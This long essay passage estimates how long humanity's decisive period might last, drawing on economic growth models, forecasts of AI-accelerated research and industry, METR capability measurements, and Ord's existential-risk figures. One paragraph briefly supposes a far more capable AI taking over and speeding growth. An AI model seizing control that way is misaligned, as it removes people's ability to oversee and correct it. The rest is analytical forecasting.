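In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky says a common reaction to this argument was to ask him to call back in a few thousand years. He answers that he tries to see things like an observer who is billions of years old, to whom growth at today's rate has only just begun. The present looks strange from that view, but the reaction is fair if the question is how long the pivotal period lasts. A catastrophe or a permanent dictatorship could end that period this century, with nearly all the room for growth unused.

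The period also doesn't have to end when rapid growth does. Sandberg and Manheim think the limit implies a kind of turning point, because exponential growth has to give way to something slower. But they don't claim that the turning point is near, or that decisions made before it are irreversible. Humanity might carry out what MacAskill calls a *long reflection*, a safe period spent working out what to do with the future, only after growth has slowed. The most important decisions would then come after the rapid growth had ended.

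MacAskill uses the limit more carefully. Unusually fast growth can't continue for another 10,000 years. So, he argues, if you think there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in an era of such growth, you should think there is at least a 10% chance that our time is among the most influential 10,000 years.

Inventions have come unusually fast in recent centuries, so the 10% is worth taking seriously if a few inventions decide humanity's future, even though it isn't a measurement. Karnofsky notes that *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery* starts four million years ago, yet 553 of its 654 pages cover the time since 1500. Reference books may favour recent events, but that bias would have to be enormous to explain so uneven a split.

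MacAskill's inference gives any particular century only a small probability. Spread evenly over 10,000 years, 10% is only 0.1% per century. If the economy can still grow by a factor of $10^{10}$, the same 10% is spread over about 1,160 years, or a little under 1% per century. MacAskill acknowledges that the argument gives no reason to favour this century over one two thousand years from now. He also suggests that fast growth could reduce influence, because people who care about the distant future have an advantage when they can make reliable long-term plans, and rapid change makes such plans much harder.

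The argument also assumes that fast growth comes in one stretch. Karnofsky points out that the economy could collapse and recover, perhaps many times. Each recovery would add centuries of fast growth without bringing the economy closer to its maximum size, so these centuries could be spread over much more than 10,000 years.

### The simmer scenario

Karnofsky lists three alternatives to steady 2% growth: stagnation, explosion and collapse. *This Can Go On*, a reply on the Progress Forum, adds a fourth, in which growth slows to between 0.2% and 0.5% a year and stays there for 25,000 years. The post calls this the *simmer scenario* and presents it as plausible, though not necessarily the most likely outcome. The scenario lasts 25,000 years because the nearest other galaxy is 25,000 light-years away, so humanity can use only the Milky Way until then.

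The sustainable rate depends on how much matter it takes to support an economy the size of today's. The post's figures seem to assume only about $10^{56}$ atoms, which is closer to Hanson's count for the solar system ($10^{57}$) than to his count for the galaxy. Using $10^{70}$ atoms makes the scenario easier to sustain:

| Matter needed per present-day world economy | Growth rate in *This Can Go On* | Growth rate with $10^{70}$ atoms |
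|---|---|---|
| One atom | Just over 0.5% | 0.65% |
| One human body | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| Every living human's body | 0.17% | 0.30% |
| The whole Earth | 0.06% | 0.18% |

Sandberg and Manheim get similar rates over a longer time. If people turned the galaxy's entire mass into humans who each produced a million dollars a year for 100,000 years, the implied growth rate would be 0.08%. To reach about 0.5%, they have to assume each person produces $10^{100}$ dollars a year and that settling the galaxy takes only 60,000 years.

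So the simmer scenario is physically possible, at least for 25,000 years, but what happens next is more doubtful. The post predicts that growth will continue for billions of years as humanity spreads to other galaxies, with the economy growing in proportion to the volume of space humanity has reached. That volume grows with the cube of time, so after $t$ years of expansion its growth rate is at most $3/t$ a year. After 25,000 years that is 0.012%, and even this assumes that matter is spread evenly through space. In fact, the nearest galaxies are small, and the next large one, Andromeda, is about two million light-years away. Sandberg and Manheim expect little room for expansion before humanity reaches it.

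*This Can Go On* argues that simmering makes lock-in implausible. It guesses that at 2% growth, an invention as important as the computer arrives every 50 years. At 0.2%, one would arrive every 500 years, or about 50 over 25,000 years. The printing press helped to cause wars, new religious movements and revolutions. If comparable inventions keep arriving, the argument goes, no arrangement lasts forever and no century is especially important.

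In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky describes one way lock-in could happen. Rulers have so far lost power because they die, and because new technologies and ideas change who is strong. With sufficiently advanced medicine, a dictator might not age, and once there was nothing left to discover, no new technology or idea would threaten them. If invention continued, new technologies and ideas could still threaten a dictator who did not age.

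But it wouldn't remove the first part, and growth in one area doesn't mean that everything else changes. Every American state has had two senators since the 1780s, while the US economy has grown more than a thousandfold. A government that wanted to stay in power for 25,000 years could welcome better medicines and faster spacecraft while suppressing anything that threatened it. It would have about 350 years to adjust each time the economy doubled, compared with 35 today.

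Steady invention also provides more chances for a decisive event. If each of those 50 inventions has a 5% chance of letting somebody settle humanity's future permanently, there is a 92% chance that at least one does. That century would be extraordinarily important, even though the economy grew no faster than in the centuries around it.

*This Can Go On* argues that an AI far more capable than people, if it took over, could also raise growth a lot, so this would be an explosion and not a simmer of slow, steady growth. That may be true, but it makes the claim partly a matter of definition, because it excludes the most discussed route to lock-in. The argument also assumes that whoever is in charge would want faster growth. The safer conclusion is that slow, steady growth makes it harder to guess which century will be decisive.

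### Evidence that growth is already slowing

In most long-range forecasts, growth slows well before physical limits would force it to. According to a review of published projections cited in Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, growth in income per person will most likely keep declining in most countries over the coming decades.

One cause is that new ideas are getting harder to find. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky compares innovation to mining, because people can make each discovery only once and tend to make the easiest ones first. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing growth with the research effort behind it. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US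 economy, research productivity had halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

Humanity can't keep doubling the number of researchers if its population stops growing. The UN projected in 2024 that world population would rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Karnofsky sees this as a break in an old feedback loop, in which more people produced more ideas, which produced more wealth, which allowed more people. The last step stopped working around two centuries ago, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer.

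A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let $A$ be the level of productivity and $N$ the number of researchers, and suppose that

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{\alpha N}{A^{\beta}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The figures of Bloom and his co-authors for the whole US economy imply a $\beta$ of about 3. If growth starts at 2% a year and the number of researchers stays the same, growth falls to 1% after about 17 years and 0.2% after 150. By then productivity has slightly more than doubled. After 10,000 years it is only about eight times today's level, so the supply of ideas would hold growth back long before the supply of atoms did.

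If the number of researchers shrinks, progress eventually stops. Charles Jones worked out this case in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). When $N$ falls at a steady rate $\eta$ and growth starts at $g_0$, productivity never rises above

$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta g_0}{\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

times its starting level. With 2% initial growth and a 1% yearly decline in researchers, that is about 1.9. With a decline of only 0.1% a year, it is about 3.9. Jones calls the outcome an "empty planet", in which living standards level off while the population gradually disappears.

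These figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts covering thousands of years, because they rest on less than a century of American data and $\beta$ is much lower for computer chips than for the economy as a whole. The number of researchers could keep rising for a long time even if the population fell, because many talented people in poor countries never get the chance to do research. AI that did research would act like a huge increase in $N$.

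The population may not keep shrinking. If some groups keep having many children generation after generation, they will eventually make up most of the population. Hanson worries instead that once economic growth slows enough, population growth could overtake it and incomes would fall. In a passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, he argues that wages have risen because the economy has grown faster than people could produce more trained workers. Population decline seems more plausible as a danger for the next few centuries than as a permanent state.

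Slower innovation could make the pivotal period much longer. If each computer-scale invention has a 5% chance of settling humanity's future, as in the invented example above, the decisive one would on average be the 20th. Reaching it would take 1,000 years at one invention every 50 years, and 10,000 years at one every 500. This is roughly how MacAskill came to think in 2020 that the period could last for thousands or even tens of thousands of years. He called the past 250 years of rapid progress a historical anomaly, and cited slowing growth in the richest economies and the prospect of a shrinking population.

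In Jones's model, the decisive invention might never come. By the Progress Forum's guess, one invention as important as the computer accompanies each 2.7-fold rise in the economy. If productivity can only double, humanity may not get another, and the chance that a new invention settles the future is under 5%. Without a decisive invention, the pivotal period would continue until something else ended it, such as a war fought with existing weapons.

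## How far AI could shorten the period

If new ideas come slowly, the pivotal period could last for thousands of years. AI that could do research would shorten it, because companies can add chips and copies of a model much faster than people can raise and educate new researchers. How much shorter the period would be depends on when AI gains that ability and how much it speeds up research.

### Whether growth has sped up before

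The world economy once grew too slowly for anyone alive to notice, which makes another big speed-up easier to take seriously. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits three periods of steady growth to estimates of world output over two million years. In this model, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Each period's growth is more than a hundred times as fast as the last. After another jump of that size, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

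That is a lot to conclude from so few jumps, and parts of the model have proved inaccurate. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year. Hanson thought the economy was halfway through a slow transition to that rate, but it still grows at around 3%. He also estimated the date of the next jump by assuming that the industrial period would contain as many doublings as earlier ones. His preferred model gave 1976 or 1996, both of which had already passed when he wrote.

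In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a curve, with random shocks, to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. On this curve, growth gets faster as the economy gets bigger. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the last, the next would take about 13 years and the one after that about eight, and output would become infinite by about 2057. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

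Roodman takes the result as a sign that growth is unstable, and doesn't expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. Such curves can also fail as forecasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Economic growth since 1990 has also been slower than Roodman's model predicts.

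In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel objects to both the data and the choice of curve. One widely used set of population estimates, covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC, seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an old book. He argues that a one-time rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration. If he's right, history gives much less reason to expect another rise.

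One reply in the comments is that a model with several separate jumps should fit better because it has more adjustable numbers, but it fits badly after 1500, when the data are best. Another comment objects that if the growth rate is proportional to $Y^B$, where $Y$ is world output, Garfinkel mostly tested whether $B$ equals one. Any $B$ above zero eventually gives infinite output, and the comment estimates $B$ at about 0.55. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

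Knowing why growth accelerated in the past is more useful than knowing the exact curve. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), published by Open Philanthropy, argues that a feedback loop between population, ideas and wealth can explain the long acceleration, and that the loop's breakdown can explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy can buy more AI systems to do research. The report calls growth above 30% a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". At 30%, the economy doubles every 2.6 years.

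### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from trends in AI instead of economic history. They ask what happens after *parity*, the point when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers combined. Writing in March 2025, they thought parity was likely within two decades and possible much sooner.

| Input | Growth per year |
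|---|---|
| Computing power used to train the largest models | 4.5 times |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3 times |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5 times |
| Human research effort | 1.04 times |

Multiplying the first two rows gives more than tenfold growth a year in effective training compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that this growth cuts the computing power needed to run a model of given ability about tenfold each year. The price of matching GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, had fallen 500-fold in under three years. With the computing power available to run models also growing 2.5-fold a year, companies could run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before.

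The paper describes growth in AI research effort as 600 times faster than growth in human research, based on yearly increases of 2,400% and 4%. But measured by how often each doubles, AI research effort would grow about 80 times as fast.

These trends can't continue indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow by another factor of roughly 10,000 before they hit limits on power and other inputs. Their conservative scenario therefore assumes that training runs have already stopped growing at parity and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Training methods still get 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the computing power for running models doubles. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (The paper later gives ten billion-fold as its low estimate, which conflicts with its own table.)

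To turn effort into progress, they use the earlier model of ideas getting harder to find, with one extra exponent:

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{\alpha S^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, measured by productivity, and $S$ is total research effort. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and $\beta$ is 2.4. When effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by a steady $0.75 \times 4\% / 2.4$, or 1.25% a year. A century of progress is 100 years at that rate, which makes the economy about 3.5 times as productive.

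To make progress ten times as fast, research effort first has to rise by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5. It then has to grow by 40% a year, because ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. After ten years it has grown about 620-fold. The conservative scenario produces 16,000 times more than that, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would yield over 300 years of progress in a decade. (Solving the equation in continuous time gives about 280.)

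The result doesn't require AI to improve itself through what the paper calls a *software feedback loop*, in which AI systems that do research find better methods, which are then used to build better AI researchers. The paper gives this loop roughly even odds of accelerating progress, because each round might bring a smaller gain than the last. For example, the first successful office photocopier, in 1959, must have helped its makers design the next one, but that feedback didn't lead photocopiers to dominate the economy.

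In the aggressive scenario, the loop works and AI research effort grows 25-fold a year. By the end of the decade, there is ten million times more of it than in the conservative scenario, but the same equation converts this into about 660 years of progress, only a little over twice as much. Effort could grow just 2.2-fold a year and still produce a century of progress.

So the result depends much less on exact growth rates than on two assumptions. The first is that AI can do nearly all the thinking in research. The second, which is weaker, is that extra thinking will keep producing progress even if everything else research needs grows slowly.

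### Experiments, equipment and other bottlenecks

Researchers also need laboratories, materials and time. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever its designers are. Tasks that AI does badly also limit how fast research can go. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two ways to include such limits. The first treats research effort as a combination of thinking, $C$, and physical inputs, $P$:

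$$S = C^{0.7}P^{0.3}$$

The 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending. In the second, each tenfold increase in thinking adds the same amount to the speed of progress, because the remaining tasks have to happen one after another.

Applied to the conservative scenario, these formulas give very different answers:

| How research works | Years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|
| Only thinking matters | 280 |
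| Thinking counts for 70%, physical inputs stay fixed | 170 |
| Each tenfold increase in thinking adds a fixed amount, ideas don't get harder | 70 |
| The same, but ideas get harder at the usual rate | 40 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the case is no longer clear under the formula in the last two rows. They calculate that progress would be about 13 times as fast as today once thinking has grown ten million-fold. But progress would reach that speed only at the end of the decade, and would average about seven times today's pace. The result in the second row also depends on the 70% share it assumes. If the true share were below about half, and physical inputs stayed fixed, the conservative scenario would produce less than a century of progress.

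Economists have another formula that is less favourable to AI, and Hanson used a version of it to join his growth periods together:

$$S = \left(0.7C^{a} + 0.3P^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

When $a$ is negative, thinking and physical inputs are poor substitutes for each other, and unlimited thinking alone can't raise research effort above $0.3^{1/a}$ times its starting level. That ceiling is 3.3 times if $a$ is −1 and 11 times if it is −0.5. Tenfold progress requires research effort to reach at least 21.5 times its starting level, which is impossible in both cases unless laboratories and equipment grow too. Nobody has measured $a$ in a world where thinking is extremely abundant.

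MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments. By early 2025, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had made more than 200 million predictions. Finding all those shapes by experiment would have taken millions of researcher-years.

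They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly while medicine barely progressed. The average is a good measure of how much progress there would be, but it is less helpful for predicting when the pivotal period ends, because that depends on particular inventions. A century of mathematical progress in a decade wouldn't give anyone a robot army or a ship that could reach another star. AI could bring the decisive inventions very quickly if they are mostly software, but if they need new factories, their timing depends on how fast those can be built.

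### Factories that build factories

Machines have never multiplied on their own, because people have had to build and run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that to change if AI learns to control robots as skilfully as people control their hands. Robots could then mine materials and build power stations, chip plants and more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an *industrial explosion*. They expect it to start gradually, with AI designing the first robots and managing the people who build them.

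One estimate of how fast automated factories could multiply starts from construction times. New power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, though Tesla's Shanghai factory took ten months. If a set of automated factories can produce a second set in two years, and three quarters of them are used to build more factories, the total grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every 2.5 years. US manufacturing figures suggest a similar timescale. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth.

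A second estimate comes from what a robot could earn. A robot that works almost around the clock could earn $250,000 a year by doing the work of about five people who are each paid $50,000. If it cost $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in under six months. If owners spent all the earnings on more robots, the number of robots would double in about the same time. This assumes that wages don't fall as robots arrive, and that factories can build robots as fast as owners want to buy them. The factory estimate seems the better guide to how quickly the whole physical economy could start to grow.

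Growth could then speed up as robots got cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total installed. If the same happened with robots and factories, they would cost half as much after about three doublings, and the next doubling would take half as long as the first. If the first doubling took 2.5 years, even an unlimited number of doublings would take only about 15 years. In practice, physical limits on energy use would stop growth before then, because after 13 doublings energy use would be close to all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

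MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that output might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week under ideal conditions. They acknowledge that industry, unlike fruit flies, can be slowed by the need for planning permission. But they think that slow permits would be very costly for any country that kept them, and that a country without them would soon have most of the world's industry. That is plausible if factories can double every few years, and if other countries keep selling that country materials and don't attack it.

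### How fast AI is improving now

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

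MacAskill and Moorhouse used a doubling time of seven months and thought AI might do many month-long tasks within three to six years. If the current pace continues, time horizons will reach a working month before the end of 2027. Earlier in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. The latest doubling time still implies about tenfold growth a year, so there was no sign of that slowdown by November.

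METR also spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), METR concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to three times. METR's best guess was that 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in research. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

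Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) says that if the speed-up compounds, simple extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The evidence for such a forecast is hard for outsiders to check. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but wasn't confident about this and had changed its mind several times.

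Figures from everyday work look less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its coding agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work, and that the gap is growing.

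Naam is right that a 27-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do half of all 27-hour jobs, but OpenAI's figures still show fast progress. Its agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at those fairly low success rates at least doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth in the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and that level of reliability probably matters more for replacing researchers altogether.

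The speed-up may also be limited to certain fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds it mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and so train AI on them. In 2026, as Rodriguez notes, AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation that progress would accelerate most in fields that need no experiments, such as mathematics, but it provides little evidence about the fields where they expect slower progress.

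So far, AI has had little effect on the economy as a whole. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, and finds the signs of higher productivity debatable and not large. This is some, but not strong, evidence against a rapid transformation, because the argument for one is about what happens after AI can do nearly all research, and people still direct most research.

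### When the fast part might begin

The wait for the pivotal period to end includes the time until AI transforms research, and forecasters disagree by decades about how long that will take. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records.

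Some people have since moved to much earlier dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel hosted the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

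Explosive technological progress might not begin until long after human-level AI arrives. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers on how soon such progress would follow once AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimates were a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within 30. These estimates are older than most of the evidence above, but they had barely changed since 2016. They suggest that the wait for AGI and the delay between AGI and rapid change could both last decades.

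### Whether deliberate delay would lengthen it

Companies and governments could slow AI down on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and make the model's behaviour more reliable. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

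That is about one day of postponement for every 17 days of delay. A low figure makes sense when Anthropic alone delays one training run, because its smaller experiments and other companies' work continue. If every leading company stopped both training and research for six weeks, the postponement would presumably be much closer to six weeks.

Whether postponement lengthens the pivotal period depends on when the period begins. If it began in 1945, every year of postponement adds a year, as long as nothing else ends it first. If it begins only when AI can automate science, postponing that moment moves the whole period later without changing its length. Slowing progress after that moment would lengthen the period.

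MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to slow the fastest stage. A country or alliance with a big lead could choose to go more slowly, especially if it credibly promised to share power and benefits with its rivals. Governments could require safety tests before release, though this would probably need international agreement, since otherwise it would just favour countries without the rule. They also suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers found more of the easy software improvements now, AI would have fewer left to find once it took over the research, so the fastest stage would be less extreme.

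A badly designed pause could shorten the fast stage. If companies stopped improving software for five years but kept building chips, AI researchers would later begin with far more computing power and just as many easy improvements to find. Pausing both chips and software would avoid this but would be harder to negotiate and enforce.

### Calendar time and the amount of change

Much of the disagreement about length makes more sense if the amount of change in a period is separated from the years it takes. Suppose the pivotal period ends after a certain amount of technological progress, measured in years at the ordinary pace. Suppose also that progress becomes ten times as fast when AI reaches parity, and stays that fast. Counting from 2026, the period would last this many more years:

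| Progress needed | Parity in 2030 | Parity in 2050 | No speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 14 | 32 | 100 |
| 300 years | 34 | 52 | 300 |
| 1,000 years | 104 | 122 | 1,000 |

The date of parity matters a great deal if only a century of progress is needed, but if a thousand years of progress is needed, a 20-year disagreement about that date matters far less than the size of the speed-up. The bottom row matches the earlier example, in which the decisive invention was on average the 20th invention as important as the computer. Someone could accept that example and still expect the period to last only about a century if they also expect AI to speed up progress.

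This calculation assumes that progress has a meaningful unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale measures how much better one AI model is than another in the way that degrees measure how much hotter one day is than another. Productivity is a better unit for technology as a whole, but a century of productivity growth might contain many decisive inventions or none.

It also assumes that the period ends because of technological change. But some events that could end the period happen at human speed, such as a treaty negotiation or the retirement of a generation of leaders. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If technology sped up but people didn't, it would be as if everyone in that century had been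 awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Karnofsky's series runs from the bacteria's most important five billion years to a digital person's most important day. It makes the most sense as a list of periods containing similar amounts of change. He adds in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* that a decade might feel to digital people the way a century or longer feels to us. They might have plenty of time to think about each decision, while humans would vote in only two or three US presidential elections in the same ten years.

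## How accumulating risk limits a dangerous period

The pivotal period could be short even if technology never speeds up. Humanity would probably survive one century of high risk but is very unlikely to survive twenty, so a dangerous enough period has to end fairly soon, either because the risk falls or because humanity doesn't survive. Ord's forecast of a few centuries rests on this reasoning, which applies only if danger defines the period and depends on an accurate estimate of the risk.

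### From one in six to a few centuries

Ord's one in six for this century is far higher than his best guess for the 20th, which is about a 1 in 100 risk of extinction or permanent collapse. If every century were as dangerous as this one, the chance of surviving $n$ centuries would be

$$\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^n$$

If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 40% chance of surviving five centuries and a 16% chance of surviving ten. The chance of survival would halve every 3.8 centuries. So if people are still around in 5,000 years, the risk almost certainly fell well below one in six at some point, or was never that high.

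A constant risk is only an illustration, and Ord fears that the risk will rise. If it rose by half each century, to 25% in the next century and 37.5% in the one after, humanity's chance of survival would drop below 50% during the third century and below 3% by the end of the fifth.

Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10, more than half of his one in six total. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen technological risks account for about 1 in 30 each. Without AI, the remaining risks add up to about 7% per century, and at that rate humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving roughly 1,000 years. The AI risk is also the least likely to stay this high century after century, because much of the worry is about the transition when AI first becomes more capable than people, which humanity may go through only once.

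Ord has not changed his estimate of the total risk much since. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he judges that climate risk has fallen and nuclear risk has risen, while the risks from pandemics and AI show no clear trend. He gave no new total there, but said that none of his rounded estimates had moved far. On The Generalist podcast in 2025, he still put the risk this century at roughly one in six.

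### How much depends on the estimate

Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a similar figure, a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, according to David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*. Estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, were much lower. The median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median expert 6%. These extinction figures leave out catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship, so they aren't directly comparable with Ord's.

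Natural risks are lower still. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that they must be below about 1 in 1,000 per century, because otherwise humanity would probably not have lasted 2,000 centuries. His own estimate for them is 1 in 10,000. This table treats each figure as a constant risk per century:

| Risk per century | Whose figure | Half-life | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
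|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | Ord, for this century | 380 years | 16% | 1 in 80 million |
| 6% | Median expert in the tournament | 1,100 years | 54% | 0.2% |
| 1% | Median superforecaster | 6,900 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | Ord's upper limit for natural risk | 69,000 years | 99% | 90% |
| 0.01% | Ord's estimate of natural risk | 690,000 years | 99.9% | 99% |

At a risk of 1% per century, humanity would face a hundred times more danger than nature alone poses, and could remain at that level of risk for thousands of years. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure can still believe in a time of perils, but the accumulation of risk gives them no reason to think it will end within a few centuries.

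Humanity's survival since 1945 doesn't help much in choosing between these figures. The chance of surviving 81 years is 86% if the risk is one in six per century and 99% if it is 1% per century, so having survived favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.15.

### A short period need not end well

High risk can support two claims that are easy to confuse: that the dangerous period will probably be short, and that *if humanity survives it*, it will probably turn out to have been short.

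The dangerous period will probably be short because either catastrophe or lasting safety would end it. If the risk of catastrophe stays at one in six per century, there is at least an 84% chance that the period will end within 1,000 years, even if lasting safety is impossible.

The claim about survivors also depends on a real chance that safety comes early. Suppose safety arrives after either two centuries or twenty, with equal probability. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity has a 69% chance of surviving two dangerous centuries but only a 2.6% chance of surviving twenty. So in about 96% of the cases where humanity reaches safety, the dangerous period lasts two centuries. If safety always took at least twenty centuries to arrive, every civilisation that reached it would have gone through at least 2,000 dangerous years, even though most civilisations would have died within the first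 1,000.

Neither claim is a reason to expect safety. A diver who has run out of air won't be alive underwater for long, but she may drown before she reaches the surface. Divers who do reach it will have done so quickly, but that doesn't improve her chances. In the example with two possible dates for safety, humanity's overall chance of reaching safety is only 36%.

Ord doesn't make this mistake. He thinks humanity will probably get through the period because people cause the largest risks and can therefore reduce them.

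Surviving for a long time could also mean that the risk was low all along. Someone undecided between a constant risk of one in six per century and a constant 1% should be about 85% confident in the 1% figure if humanity gets through the next 1,000 years. They would have no reason to think that anything had made the world safer.

### What a long dangerous period would cost

A simple model shows how much the length of the dangerous period matters to the rest of humanity's future. Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed early versions of it. Adamczewski, writing as Sittler, presented his in *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018). Thorstad extended the model to cover a time of perils.

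Suppose each century humanity survives has the same value, $v$. The chance of extinction is $r$ per century for $N$ centuries, counting this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level, $r_l$. Suppose also that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, but can't change the risk in later centuries.

The action raises the chance of surviving this century by $fr$. The gain is therefore $fr$ times the value of everything humanity gets if it survives this century:

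$$fr\left[\,v\,\frac{1-(1-r)^N}{r} + (1-r)^{N-1}V_{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Inside the brackets, the first part is the value of the dangerous centuries, including this one, with each later century weighted by the chance of surviving to its end. The second part is the chance of getting through the other $N-1$ dangerous centuries, multiplied by the expected value of the safe future after them, $V_{\text{safe}} = v(1-r_l)/r_l$. Multiplying out gives

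$$\text{gain} = fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}V_{\text{safe}}$$

The first part can never be more than $fv$. If the danger lasts forever, the whole gain is $fv$, whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk for one century is then worth the same as halving a 2% risk, because the more dangerous world has less of a future to save.

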